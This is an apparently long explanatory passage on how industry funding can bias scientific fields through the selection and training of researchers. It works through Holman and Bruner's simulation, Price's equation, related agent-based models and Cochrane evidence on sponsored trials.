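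The simulated scientists treat every result as equally informative, whoever produced it, and update as if all their colleagues were measuring the same success rate. Suppose the two cardiologists from earlier, who record 52% and 44% for the drug, run 80 and 60 trials per round. Together they report 68 successes in 140 trials on average, or 48.6%. If the company funds the first cardiologist, the pooled rate rises to 49.0% with F = 20 and to 50.0% with F = 100. A simulated colleague who hears both sets of results treats the increase as evidence about the drug, although the only change is that the first cardiologist runs more trials.

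A real colleague might well notice a problem. After ten rounds without funding, the first cardiologist would have run 800 trials and the second 600. The eight-point difference between their results would be about three times its standard error, the amount it would typically vary by chance. A statistician would suspect that the two were measuring different things and ask how each defined success. Cardiologists in 1980 knew that some of their colleagues were counting extra heartbeats and others were counting deaths.

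Holman and Bruner call their scientists rational, and the scientists do apply Bayes' rule correctly to the results they hear. But they falsely assume that everyone uses the same method, and they never check. The simulation therefore doesn't show that funding would mislead scientists who took differences in method into account.

Someone who did notice the difference could give each laboratory equal weight, however many trials it ran. For the two cardiologists this gives 48%, and extra trials by one of them no longer change the figure. This protection would weaken over time, though, because the first cardiologist's former students would set up their own laboratories, and each would count as another independent source.

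## Why do a field's methods drift when no scientist changes method?

A field's mix of methods can change even if every scientist keeps the same method for life. Scientists retire, and newcomers learn more often from some of the remaining scientists than from others. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, compare the process to the evolution of the giraffe. Necks grew longer without any giraffe having to stretch its own, because long-necked giraffes got more food and left more offspring.

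The simulated community of Holman and Bruner meets Darwin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, and the scientists use methods that yield different success rates for the same drug. The variation must affect reproduction, and scientists whose methods qualify for the company's funding run more trials and so train more newcomers. Offspring must resemble their parents, and each newcomer copies her teacher's method exactly. The company is responsible only for the link between method and reproduction. Without its money, productive scientists would still train more newcomers, but their productivity would not depend on their methods.

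### How one newcomer shifts the average

Suppose that 5 of 20 scientists have methods that overstate the drug's success rate by 6 percentage points, and the other 15 have methods that understate it by 2, so the average bias is zero. (These numbers are close to those in the simulation at σ = 0.05, where methods above the funding threshold overstate the rate by 6.1 points on average and the rest understate it by 2.3.) With a funding boost of F = 100, the five each run 175 trials per round, while the others each run 75. A newcomer has a 44% chance of copying one of the five, so her expected bias is 0.4375 × 6 − 0.5625 × 2, or +1.5 points.

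The general formula comes from George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, showed that selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average reproductive success. In this setting:

newcomer's expected bias − community's average bias = Cov(output, method bias) ÷ average output

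Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Each scientist contributes the product of how far her output is above average and how far her bias is above average, and the covariance is the average of these contributions. In the example, average output is 100 trials. Each funded scientist contributes 75 × 6 = 450, and each of the others contributes (−25) × (−2) = 50. The average over all 20 is 150, and dividing it by the average output of 100 gives 1.5 points again.

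The formula follows from the copying rule. A newcomer copies each scientist with a probability proportional to that scientist's output, so her expected bias is the average of output × bias, divided by average output. Subtracting the community's average bias leaves the covariance of output and bias, divided by average output.

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that the covariance also equals a slope multiplied by a variance. The slope is the number of extra trials that go with each extra point of bias, and the variance measures how much methods differ. In the example, the slope is 12.5 trials per point and the variance is 12, so the covariance is 150. If either is zero, selection stops. The variance is zero if everyone uses the same method, and the slope is zero on average if the company gives all 20 scientists the same boost or picks five by lottery.

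With the simulation's normal distributions and F = 100, the expected gap is about 0.3 points at σ = 0.02, 1.6 at σ = 0.05 and 3.4 at σ = 0.10. At F = 20 and σ = 0.05, it is 0.4 points. Each newcomer is one of 20 scientists, so a gap of 1.6 points raises the community's average by about 0.08 points per departure. In the worked example, the gap is still about 1.6 points when 10 scientists use funded methods, but it falls to 1.0 when 15 do and to zero when all 20 do, because everyone then qualifies for the same boost.

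Price's full equation has another term, for systematic differences between learners and their teachers. It is zero in the simulation because newcomers copy exactly, but real students may simplify what they learn. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, Nettle (2020) simulates 1,000 singers whose songs become simpler over 20 generations. In one version, learners prefer teachers with simple songs. In another, they choose teachers at random but forget some of the complicated parts. In a third, they prefer teachers with complex songs but forget so much that the songs become simpler anyway. Complexity declines almost identically in all three. A historian who finds a field moving towards quick tests therefore cannot infer from the trend alone that funded laboratories trained more students, because students may have been dropping the most laborious parts of their teachers'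 methods.

### Which method takes over?

Over many replacements, luck matters as well as the average. No new methods arise in Holman and Bruner's model, so a method disappears for good when the last scientist using it leaves. Eventually, all 20 scientists use one original member's method, whether or not a company is involved.

Holman and Bruner do not calculate whose method is likely to survive, but the mathematics of the Moran process gives an approximation. Suppose every unfunded scientist runs 75 trials per round, the average, and every funded one runs 75 + F. Let r be the funded output divided by the unfunded output. Hindersin and Traulsen (2014), in *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations*, give the standard formula for the chance that a type with i members eventually takes over a population of N:

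chance of takeover = (1 − 1/rⁱ) ÷ (1 − 1/rᴺ)

When r is 1, the chance is i/N, so without the company's money, the five funded scientists among 20 would have had a 25% chance of supplying the final method.

The final method may still rank the two treatments correctly. With σ = 0.05 and a funding threshold of T = 0.03, about 57% of funded methods and 11.5% of the others wrongly favour the drug. At F = 20, the final method has a 70% chance of being a funded one, so the chance that it is wrong is 0.70 × 57% + 0.30 × 11.5%, or 43%.

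| Funding boost (F) | Relative output (r) | Chance that a funded method takes over | Chance that the final method wrongly favours the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 25% | 23% |
| 20 | 1.27 | 70% | 43% |
| 100 | 2.33 | 99% | 56% |

Even without funding, the final method is wrong 23% of the time, whereas the average of all 20 original methods is almost never wrong. Turnover alone therefore makes the community much less reliable, because the errors of many methods tend to cancel out and turnover eventually leaves only one method. This helps explain why Holman and Bruner found that accuracy fell as method diversity rose, even with no company in the model.

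At F = 100, a funded method is almost certain to take over, but the company has only slightly better than even odds of getting the answer it wants, because it ignores scientists' rates for no drug when choosing whom to fund. If it instead funded five scientists whose methods all ranked the drug higher, the chance of a wrong final method would equal the chance of takeover, which is 70% at F = 20 and 99% at F = 100.

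Some simplifications in Holman and Bruner's model matter little. A newcomer cannot copy the scientist who has just left, and allowing this lowers the takeover chances to about 68% and 98%. The company also has an unlimited budget. If it instead spent the same amount every round as in the first, divided equally among the scientists who qualified, the chances would be about 74% and more than 99%. A fixed budget gives each funded scientist more money when few are left, which makes their methods less likely to die out.

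Time is a more serious limitation. Without funding, one method needs 361 departures on average to take over a community of 20, or about 18 complete turnovers. Since scientists learn much faster than they are replaced, their beliefs may settle long before their methods do. Once they agree that giving no drug is better, they stop testing the drug. Their methods could later shift in its favour, and nobody would notice until a newcomer who happened to start out optimistic about it tried it again. The last column of the table therefore gives the chance that the surviving method is misleading, and does not predict how many scientists will choose the drug at a given time.

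### More data now, more trainees later

The company's money has two effects, which work at very different speeds. It leads to more results now (the data channel) and more trainees later (the training channel).

The data channel acts faster than training because its whole effect comes at once. If all 20 scientists are testing the drug and five of them qualify for funding at F = 100, the drug's pooled success rate rises by about 1.6 points as soon as the money arrives. Price's formula gives the same gap for newcomers, because in both cases each method counts in proportion to the trials run with it. After that, the pooled rate rises further only as funded methods spread through training.

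The next table shows the average course of a community in which funded methods eventually take over, again using the Moran approximation. On average, the community's success rate for no drug stays at 50% because funding does not depend on it.

| Scientists using funded methods | Average departures to reach this point | Drug's pooled success rate with F = 100 | Drug's pooled success rate if funding stops here |
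|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | 0 | 46.4% | 44.8% |
| 10 of 20 | 24 | 48.6% | 46.9% |
| 15 of 20 | 50 | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| 20 of 20 | 116 | 51.1% | 51.1% |

The drug comes out equal to no drug when about 15 of the 20 scientists use funded methods. Reaching that number takes around 50 departures, or two and a half average careers. In a field where careers last 30 years, that would be about 75 years, far too slow to explain the six-year shift in cardiology. Smaldino and McElreath note that methods also spread when researchers copy successful colleagues, which would speed up the shift. But copying involves established scientists changing their methods, which nobody does in Holman and Bruner's model.

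The training channel is slower but harder to reverse. If the company withdrew once 15 scientists were using funded methods, the drug's pooled rate would fall only from 50.0% to 49.0%, still well above the original 44.8%. Funded methods would also have a 75% chance of taking over the field by luck, compared with 25% at the start. Most of the training effect would therefore remain even if the company stopped paying and disclosed all its past payments.

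### The same process without an interested funder

Methods can evolve for the worse even if no funder prefers any particular finding. Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories that compete to publish. Each has a level of effort, which represents everything it does to avoid false positives (reports of effects that do not exist). More effort means fewer false positives but slower work. In the simulation, journals accept new findings only if they are positive.

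In a simplified version of the model, a careless, low-effort laboratory publishes more than a careful one. One in ten of the hypotheses they test is true, and both laboratories detect 80% of the true ones. The careful laboratory starts a study in 62.5% of time steps and gets a positive result for 5% of false hypotheses. The careless one starts a study in 76.5% of steps and gets a positive result for 20% of false hypotheses. Over 100 steps, the careful laboratory would publish about 8 findings, 36% of them false, and the careless one about 20, 69% of them false. If laboratories that publish more also train more of the next generation, careless methods spread.

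In the full model, one laboratory closes at each time step and a new one opens. The computer draws ten laboratories at random, and the new laboratory inherits the methods of the one with the most accumulated credit, with occasional small random changes. Effort fell until most published findings were false, though no laboratory cheated or set out to do worse work.

Replication did not prevent the decline. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a laboratory received a penalty worth 100 publications each time another laboratory failed to reproduce one of its findings. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort eventually fell to its minimum. Many careless laboratories suffered heavy losses, but a few escaped them by luck and had the most publications and the most successors.

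In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (2023), Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error in the original. In the corrected version, laboratories that could choose how often to replicate did almost nothing but replicate for a time, because journals in the model accept every replication. Effort still fell, and laboratories then went back to publishing new and mostly false findings. The main conclusion therefore held. It also held in other work that made a laboratory's chance of becoming a parent proportional to its credit, which is closer to Holman and Bruner's rule.

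The model is better evidence about the direction of change than about its speed. Each simulation ran for a million steps, or about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes, and Smaldino and McElreath assumed the rate at which new methods appeared. For evidence from real science, they collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect that exists. Power to detect small effects in the social and behavioural sciences averaged 24% and did not improve between 1960 and 2011, despite repeated appeals for larger studies. This fits their argument, but scientists may also have deliberately chosen small studies to publish more. Smaldino and McElreath think both explanations are probably partly true.

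In Smaldino and McElreath's model, poor methods spread because they directly increase the number of papers a laboratory produces. In Holman and Bruner's, a method that favours the drug is no quicker to use than any other and spreads only because the company pays for it. Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories can also become worse than any of the original ones through small random changes, while Holman and Bruner's community can end up only with a method that someone used at the start. The two pressures could combine if the company favours a method that is also quick, as the suppression test was.

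In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, O'Connor (2019) adapts Smaldino and McElreath's model to ask whether selection favours cautious or risky research. Her model starts with 50 cautious laboratories and 50 risk-taking ones. The cautious ones succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit per success, while the risk-takers succeed less often but earn more when they do. Risky research can spread even if it earns less on average. In one setting, the two kinds of laboratory were equally likely to take over, although risky projects earned an average of 0.5 units per round and cautious ones 0.8. This happens because each new laboratory copies the most successful of ten, which is often a risk-taker that has done unusually well. For the same reason, fiercer competition favoured risk-taking in the model, though it might make an individual scientist more cautious.

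This advantage depends on whether students inherit their teachers' success. A student can easily continue a teacher's cautious research programme but may not match a teacher's brilliant discovery. When O'Connor gave the students of risk-takers a new random success rate, cautious science usually took over.

Her result helps to explain why the company's funding has a lasting effect. In Holman and Bruner's model, newcomers copy their teacher's method but do not inherit the teacher's base output. The students of an unusually productive scientist are therefore no more productive than anyone else, and that scientist's method gains no lasting advantage. Company funding does carry over from teacher to student, because it depends on the method.

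## Which assumptions does the result depend on?

The company in Holman and Bruner's simulation knows, before funding anyone, how often each scientist's method will make the drug look successful. No real company knows this, and neither do the scientists. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, suspected that the whole result might depend on this assumption, since a company with that knowledge can easily pick the scientists whose results it wants. They built a simulation in which the company has to learn whom to fund as it goes along. To their surprise, the company could still mislead the community.

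### A company that learns by trial and error

In their simulation, 100 scientists study a single true hypothesis, which the company wants them to think is false. Each scientist's method gives her a fixed probability of getting a result that supports the hypothesis. The computer draws these probabilities from a bell curve centred on 0.55, so an average study is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The spread of the curve represents method diversity. A run lasts 400 rounds, and in each round the company decides separately whether to fund each scientist. Each funded scientist produces one result, which everyone sees.

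The company uses Q-learning, a standard way for a program to discover through trial and error which actions bring rewards, to decide whom to fund. It keeps a score for each scientist, which rises when she reports a result the company likes and falls when she reports one it doesn't. The company learns nothing about scientists it doesn't fund. Half the time it ignores the scores and chooses at random, which lets it find useful scientists whose first results were disappointing. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto say that a company that never chose at random would fail.

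They compared three arrangements:

- **The company alone.** The scientists quickly moved away from the truth, and in many runs they never agreed on it. When their methods differed widely, they could even agree on the false conclusion.
- **A random funder alone.** This funder has no preferences and learns nothing. In the runs that Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto traced round by round, every scientist ended up believing the truth. Across the full range of settings, the proportion who did so fell as method diversity rose.
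- **Both together.** Agreement on the truth took longer than with the random funder alone, and in some runs it never came. But the scientists' methods had to differ more before the company could get its way.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how little the company needs to know. Suppose it remembers only the last result from each scientist and wants to fund her if it liked that result. Because it chooses at random half the time, it funds her in 75% of rounds after a welcome result and in 25% after an unwelcome one. In the long run, a scientist whose studies support the truth with probability p receives money in this share of rounds:

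share of rounds funded = 0.75 ÷ (1 + 2p)

A scientist whose studies support the truth 35% of the time is therefore funded in 44% of rounds, compared with 30% for one whose studies support it 75% of the time. The next table gives the percentage of all results that support the truth. For a fair comparison, the company that knows every method also makes half its choices at random.

| Spread of methods (standard deviation) | Random funder | Company that remembers only the last result | Company that knows every method |
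|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 55% | 55% | 53% |
| 10 points | 55% | 54% | 51% |
| 20 points | 55% | 51% | 46% |
| 30 points | 55% | 46% | 43% |

Both companies can turn the majority of results against the truth, but the forgetful one needs a spread of about 22 points, while the knowledgeable one needs only about 12. If a random funder paid for its own studies alongside the forgetful company's, 51% of results would still favor the truth even at a spread of 30 points.

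### What the learning model leaves out

No scientist in this simulation retires, trains a student or changes method, so it tests only the data channel, in which the company's money immediately produces more results of the kind the company likes. The simulation shows that a funder can bias a field's conclusions without affecting training, at least while the money lasts. It cannot show whether a company that has to learn could also change the field's mix of methods.

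In this simulation, scientists without funding produce nothing, so when the company is the only funder, it controls the entire literature. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, unfunded scientists still run 50 to 100 trials per round. The company did less damage in the runs with both funders, which are closer to most real fields. The company has no budget limit and could fund all 100 scientists at once. A limited budget would reduce its share of the literature, but would also give it a reason to concentrate on the scientists it favours most.

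The learning rate sets how far each new result replaces a scientist's old score. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 the latest result replaces the old score completely. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto set it at 1.05, so the score slightly overshoots the latest result and retains almost nothing of the scientist's earlier record. They report that the value seems to affect only how long the company takes to learn, and leave a fuller check to later work. The setting probably weakens the company, which would recognise its favourites more reliably if it averaged many results.

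The result also depends on the length of the runs. Each scientist starts with an opinion equivalent to up to 1,000 earlier results on each side, so results that support the truth must outnumber those against it by about 1,000 to convince everyone. The random funder pays for about 50 studies a round, or 20,000 over the 400 rounds of a run, which produces a lead of about 2,000. With the forgetful company and a spread of 20 points, the average lead would be less than 300, and about a quarter of the scientists would still be wrong at the end. They would be convinced if the run were about four times as long. In some of the runs that ended without agreement, the company may therefore have only delayed it.

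The random funder helps because it ignores what scientists found before. Its randomness matters little, since over 400 rounds it supports each scientist about 200 times, and equal grants for everyone would have had almost the same effect. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto did not simulate a funder that rewards past output, and they suggest lotteries only as a policy worth exploring.

Their objection also weakens Holman and Bruner's simulation less than it first appears to. If the company had to judge scientists by a selection signal, an observable feature that helps it pick favourable work, it could still fund the same number of scientists as before. The expected difference between a newcomer's method bias and the community's average would then be multiplied by the correlation between the signal and the true bias. With σ = 0.05, one round of drug trials on 75 patients gives a correlation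 of about 0.66. Ten rounds, about a hundredth of a typical career in the simulation, give 0.94. At F = 100, the difference would be 1.1 percentage points after one round of observation and 1.5 after ten, instead of 1.6.

Real companies may not need a trial period. A drug company in 1980 could tell from a cardiologist's published papers whether he measured extra heartbeats or deaths. The company could not have measured his method bias, but it knew which test its drug was likely to pass.

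### When the evidence runs out

In Holman and Bruner's model, scientists can produce misleading results indefinitely because each can always run more trials with the same method. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, examined a community with a limited amount to discover. In this simulation, 30 scientists try to work out whether a hypothesis is true by answering nine yes-or-no questions. Six of the answers bear on the hypothesis, and the other three are uninformative on their own. The scientists know exactly how all the questions relate to the hypothesis, so nobody misinterprets an answer.

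Schöppl illustrates such questions with a patient who may have lung cancer. Learning whether the patient smokes changes the probability of cancer, but learning whether they recently visited Asia doesn't. A visit to Asia does bear on tuberculosis, so knowing about it could help a doctor interpret an abnormal X-ray later. A funder that wanted to slow the diagnosis would pay for research into the patient's travels.

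To represent the influence of industry, a quarter of the scientists investigate the least informative questions first. Schöppl calls this influence "obfuscating" because it directs attention away from useful evidence. Scientists have two contacts on average, and each passes on one randomly chosen answer per time step, so an uninformative answer can take the place of a useful one. Discoveries are also slow. Only about 3 of the 30 scientists would know anything at the start, and about 20 would have investigated a question of their own after 100 steps.

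From about step 10, a community with these scientists in it had beliefs further from the conclusion that all nine answers would support, and its members disagreed more with one another. Neither problem had quite gone away by step 100, but Schöppl expects both to disappear in the medium term as the other scientists find and share what is missing.

A second version represented selective sharing rather than industrial selection. Industry scientists knew all the answers from the start and shared only the misleading ones. This did more harm than the first version and roughly doubled the average error between steps 10 and 50, even though a fifth of the runs contained no misleading answers to share.

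Schöppl left out self-reinforcing rewards, so scientists gain no influence or students by working on uninformative questions. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than Holman and Bruner's: funding can slow a field down by changing what its members investigate, even if they interpret every finding perfectly. The field's recovery depends largely on the assumption that evidence runs out. Because there are only nine questions, even scientists who begin with useless ones help to complete the evidence. A company that can keep commissioning new short-term trials does not face that limit.

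### Would other settings give the same answer?

The Zollman effect shows the risk of trusting a simulation that has been run under only a few settings. Zollman believed that sparse networks of scientists would find the better of two options more often than dense ones, whatever settings he chose. Rosenstock and colleagues tested far more settings, with 4 to 100 scientists and a better option that worked 50.1% to 70% of the time, against 50% for the other. With ten scientists each running 1,000 trials per round, the sparse network's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better option worked 51% of the time, and it had disappeared at 52.5%. Sparse networks were still much slower. In communities of 100 with the smallest difference between options, the sparse network always found the better one but took 1,977 rounds on average, while the dense network took 20 and succeeded 99%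 of the time.

Bruner co-wrote that study, and his simulation with Holman is open to the same scrutiny. Their paper shows results for three values of the funding boost F (0, 20 and 100), two values of the funding threshold T (0.03 and 0.04), one community size and one difference between the treatments.

A larger F should strengthen the effect, but with diminishing returns. At σ = 0.05 and T = 0.03, Price's formula gives a gap between a newcomer's expected bias and the community's average of 0.4 points for F = 20, 1.6 for F = 100 and 4.8 for F = 1,000. The gap cannot exceed 6.1 points, the average bias of the funded methods. The effect depends on the size of the boost relative to ordinary output, so 20 extra trials would have less influence in a field where scientists already ran thousands.

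The effect of T depends on whether the company has a fixed budget. The last column of this table assumes that the company spends the same total as it would with T = 0.03 and F = 100.

| Threshold T | Scientists who qualify, out of 20 | Gap with F = 100 (points) | Gap with a fixed budget (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.03 | 5.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

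If the boost per scientist is fixed, the threshold hardly matters until it is so strict that almost nobody qualifies. The company gets more influence for its money by funding scientists who use more extreme methods if its total budget is fixed instead. A small field limits this strategy, because nobody would reach the strictest threshold in nearly two thirds of communities of 20 scientists.

The difference between the treatments may be the most important setting. At σ = 0.05, 24% of methods wrongly favour the drug when it is 5 points worse than no drug. If it were only 1 point worse, 44% would. The proportion drops to 8% at 10 points and about 0.2% at 20 points, where the company would find almost nobody whose method favoured the drug. Industrial selection can reverse a field's conclusion only when methods disagree by about as much as the treatments differ. Unlike the Zollman effect, this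 bias does not go away when scientists collect more data, because the error comes from their methods and not from small samples.

A larger community should make the company's influence on training more reliable. If F = 20, a quarter of scientists qualify and output is otherwise equal, the Moran formula from the previous section gives funded methods a 70% chance of taking over a community of 20 and a chance of over 99.9% in a community of 200. The chance is higher in the larger community because funded methods are less likely to die out by luck when fifty scientists use them than when five do. Without the company, the same methods have a 25% chance in either community. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's community of 100 does not test this prediction, because it has no turnover.

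Holman and Bruner state in a footnote that their general findings held in both dense and sparse networks, but they show no figures. A sparse network should weaken the data channel because fewer colleagues would hear a funded scientist's results. It should not affect training, because a newcomer in their simulation can copy anyone in the community, whether or not the two share results. Neither simulation lets the company choose scientists for their connections, but a company that funded the best-connected researcher in an uneven network would presumably get more for its money.

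### Different rules for students and methods

Holman and Bruner assume that a scientist's chance of training the next newcomer is proportional to her output. If newcomers ignored output when choosing teachers, the company would influence the field only through the data channel. If they favored the biggest laboratories more strongly, the company would have more influence on training. In the earlier example of 5 funded scientists among 20 with F = 100, the five train 25% of newcomers if output doesn't matter, 44% if the chance is proportional to output and 64% if it is proportional to the square of output. Holman and Bruner report only the case where it is proportional to output. Real students also choose by topic, city and reputation, which would probably bring the funded scientists' share closer to 25% unless reputation depends heavily on grants.

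The effect of new methods is harder to predict because Holman and Bruner's simulation doesn't include any. In a large community with F = 100, a quarter of the original methods qualify for funding. If one newcomer in ten brought a new method drawn from the original bell curve, the proportion of scientists using qualifying methods would settle at about 87%. If half of all newcomers did, it would settle at 46%, still well above the 25% expected without the company. New methods would therefore weaken the company's effect but not remove it.

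That calculation assumes that new methods are no more biased on average than the original ones. If newcomers instead made small changes to their teachers' methods, new methods would strengthen the effect, because the company could keep choosing the most favourable variants and the field's methods could become more biased than any its first members used. A simulation of industrial selection could easily compare the two cases, but Holman and Bruner's does not.

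### Could the scientists correct the error themselves?

Holman and Bruner's simulation has no equivalent of CAST, the trial that revealed the danger of two heart drugs by counting deaths. Every trial in the model measures success by some scientist's own method, and no experiment can settle the matter for everyone. Adding a decisive experiment would clearly weaken the result, because it would correct the community's conclusion even if most scientists kept using the biased method. How much it helped would depend on how soon somebody paid for it.

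A related simulation gives some idea of what happens when the better theory becomes easier to identify over time. *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* (Frey and Šešelja, 2018) describes a version of Zollman's model in which two rival theories start out almost equally successful. As scientists develop them, the better theory gradually succeeds more often and the worse one less often. The community can still abandon the better theory but always returns to it eventually, so Frey and Šešelja measure how long the return takes.

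Frey and Šešelja had the history of stomach ulcers in mind. Doctors dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers in the 1950s, after a large but flawed study found no bacteria in the stomach, and took it up again about 30 years later, a delay that affected a great many patients. If biased methods in Holman and Bruner's simulation also became less successful with time, industrial selection would cause a delay instead of a permanent error. Frey and Šešelja did not model a funder with a stake in the outcome, so they do not show how much such a funder could prolong the delay.

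Scientists could also protect themselves by comparing results method by method, which Holman and Bruner's scientists never do. Statisticians often use random-effects analysis, which allows that studies may differ for reasons other than chance. Suppose one scientist has run 750 trials over ten rounds and a funded colleague has run 1,750. Adding up all the trials, as the simulated scientists do, gives the funded colleague 2.3 times as much weight. With σ = 0.05, a random-effects analysis would give her only about 7% more, because after hundreds of trials most of the remaining uncertainty is about her method.

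This would remove almost all of the company's immediate influence, but would protect the community less as funded methods spread through training. Neither Holman and Bruner nor Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto gave their scientists this ability. This is probably the most important gap in the evidence, because real scientists routinely argue about one another's methods.

Distrusting colleagues who disagree is a poor substitute for such comparisons. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes earlier simulations in which scientists gave less weight to evidence from colleagues whose beliefs differed greatly from their own. These communities could split into opposing camps, whatever the shape of the network. A cardiologist can't find out whose method is biased by ignoring everyone who disagrees with her about a drug.

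Another familiar remedy, occasionally testing the option that seems worse, might even backfire. In ordinary network models, this makes a community less likely to give up on the better option too soon. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a community that has settled on no drug stops testing the drug. If its members kept testing it while their methods shifted in the drug's favour, they would begin to record better results for it and might wrongly switch to it. The simulation does not include this kind of exploration, so the prediction remains untested.

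### What can such simulations establish?

Philosophers disagree about how much anyone can learn from models this simple. Frey and Šešelja argue that showing that something is possible is not enough. They borrow a joke model from the economist Paul Pfleiderer, which leaves out liver disease, drunk driving, job loss and every other harm of alcohol, and implies that people should drink during all their waking hours. Its logic is sound, but it doesn't help anyone understand real drinking. Frey and Šešelja therefore want modellers to vary the numerical settings and the simplifying assumptions, and to find out which real situations the successful versions resemble.

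Frey and Šešelja's own work shows how much this can change a conclusion. The Zollman effect disappeared when scientists waited ten rounds before switching theories, or treated theories as equally good unless one was clearly ahead. Frey and Šešelja then looked only at runs that resembled the history of ulcer research, in which both theories had supporters at the start and the community later agreed on the wrong one. In those runs, scientists in the sparse network again spent less time on the wrong theory. Caution about switching could make more difference than the network did. Holman and Bruner's paper includes no comparable exercise.

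Frey and Šešelja are not quite right to attribute to Rosenstock and colleagues the view that such models show only how something is possible. Rosenstock and colleagues distinguish "how-possibly" models, which show that something can happen in principle, from "how-potentially" models, which describe something that might well occur in real communities and deserves investigation. They think the case for investigating is strongest when a result survives changes to the model, or when there is good reason to think its conditions hold in the world. The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests, since both would trust a result more after it had passed such tests.

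Others put less weight on robustness. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* acknowledges that many of its results change with the settings, and argues that the way they change is informative. Weatherall and colleagues rely on the historical record of the tobacco industry's tactics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Conor Mayo-Wilson and Zollman compare such models to thought experiments, which can be justified by a plausible argument or a simplified historical case, without detailed data.

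Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, distinguishes between models of things that really happen, models of things that could happen under known conditions, and models that show only that something is logically possible. Most simple models begin as the last kind because nobody yet knows which real conditions would produce their results, but testing can show that they belong to one of the first two.

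The case for industrial selection is now slightly stronger. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto showed that a company can bias a field's conclusions without perfect knowledge. Schöppl showed that steering some scientists' research can do temporary harm in a quite different kind of simulation. But neither included students who inherit funded methods, so the slower and more lasting part of Holman and Bruner's result still depends mainly on their own simulation and the general mathematics of selection.

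Rubin uses the result as a counterexample to the belief that money biases science only by corrupting scientists. In that role it needs much less support, because one plausible community in which honest scientists go wrong is enough. Rubin expects some readers to object that a verbal explanation would work just as well, and replies that anyone who spelled out the mechanism in enough detail would have built a model anyway. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulation strengthens the counterexample, because it produces the same kind of error with a company that starts out knowing nothing about anyone's results.

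A policy maker deciding how much to spend on preventing industrial selection needs to know how large the effect is, not just that it can happen. Its size depends on how much methods differ, how much extra work the company pays for, and how strongly funding affects who trains the next generation. Holman and Bruner chose values for all three without estimating them from any real field.

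## Has this kind of selection been measured in real research?

Researchers have measured several steps of industrial selection, but separately and in different fields. None of the main studies follows one field from a company's first choice of scientists to the methods their students learn. The best-documented pattern is that industry-funded studies tend to favour the company that paid for them. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would at least three other causes, and some of the best evidence supports one of those.

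Suppose 64% of the published studies that a company sponsors favour its drug, compared with 50% of independent studies. The company may have hired researchers whose methods already favoured the drug 64% of the time. It may have hired researchers who began to favour the drug only once the company was paying them. It may have designed the studies itself and compared its drug with too low a dose of a rival. Or it may have paid for 100 ordinary studies, of which 50 favoured the drug, and left 22 of the other 50 unpublished, so that 50 of the 78 published studies were favourable, which is also 64%.

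The published figures are the same in all four cases, so several causes fit them equally well. Economists call this an identification problem, and only a different kind of comparison can separate the causes.

| Explanation | Did the funded researchers already get more favourable results? | When should the gap shrink? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of researchers | Yes | When chance decides who works for the company |
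| Influence on researchers | No | When researchers don't know who is paying |
| Design by the sponsor | Not necessarily | When readers compare only studies with the same design |
| Non-publication | Not necessarily | When readers count the unpublished studies too |

Of these explanations, only selection requires researchers to differ before they receive funding. A selected researcher's record should favour the company before her first grant and change little afterwards. Even that would not establish industrial selection in Holman and Bruner's sense, which also requires the money to give her more output or influence than her colleagues. The explanations can also operate together, as when a company hires a sympathetic researcher, gives her a favourable protocol and then leaves the study unpublished if it fails.

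### What reviews of sponsored studies found

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, reviews the evidence on drugs and medical devices. The 2017 version, which updates an earlier review, includes 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies with others. In the table below, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that the outcome was 27% more common among sponsored studies.

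| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored compared with other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy results favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

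The estimate for harms is too imprecise to be very useful. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions.

Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did no worse than others on the standard quality checks. The two groups did not differ in how they randomised patients, concealed the allocation, followed patients up or chose which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or assessors from knowing who received which treatment. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto call the combination of favourable results and good quality scores a puzzle. They take it as evidence that fraud is not the main source of the favourable results, and list several choices that can pass the usual checks, including a weak comparison drug, a poor surrogate endpoint and repeated publication of the same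 results.

Industrial selection would explain the puzzle without requiring a defect in any single study. But the same pattern would appear if sponsors designed their own trials or withheld unfavourable ones. The mismatch between results and conclusions is also ambiguous, since the funding may have led authors to write more favourably, or the company may have picked enthusiasts who would have over-interpreted their data anyway.

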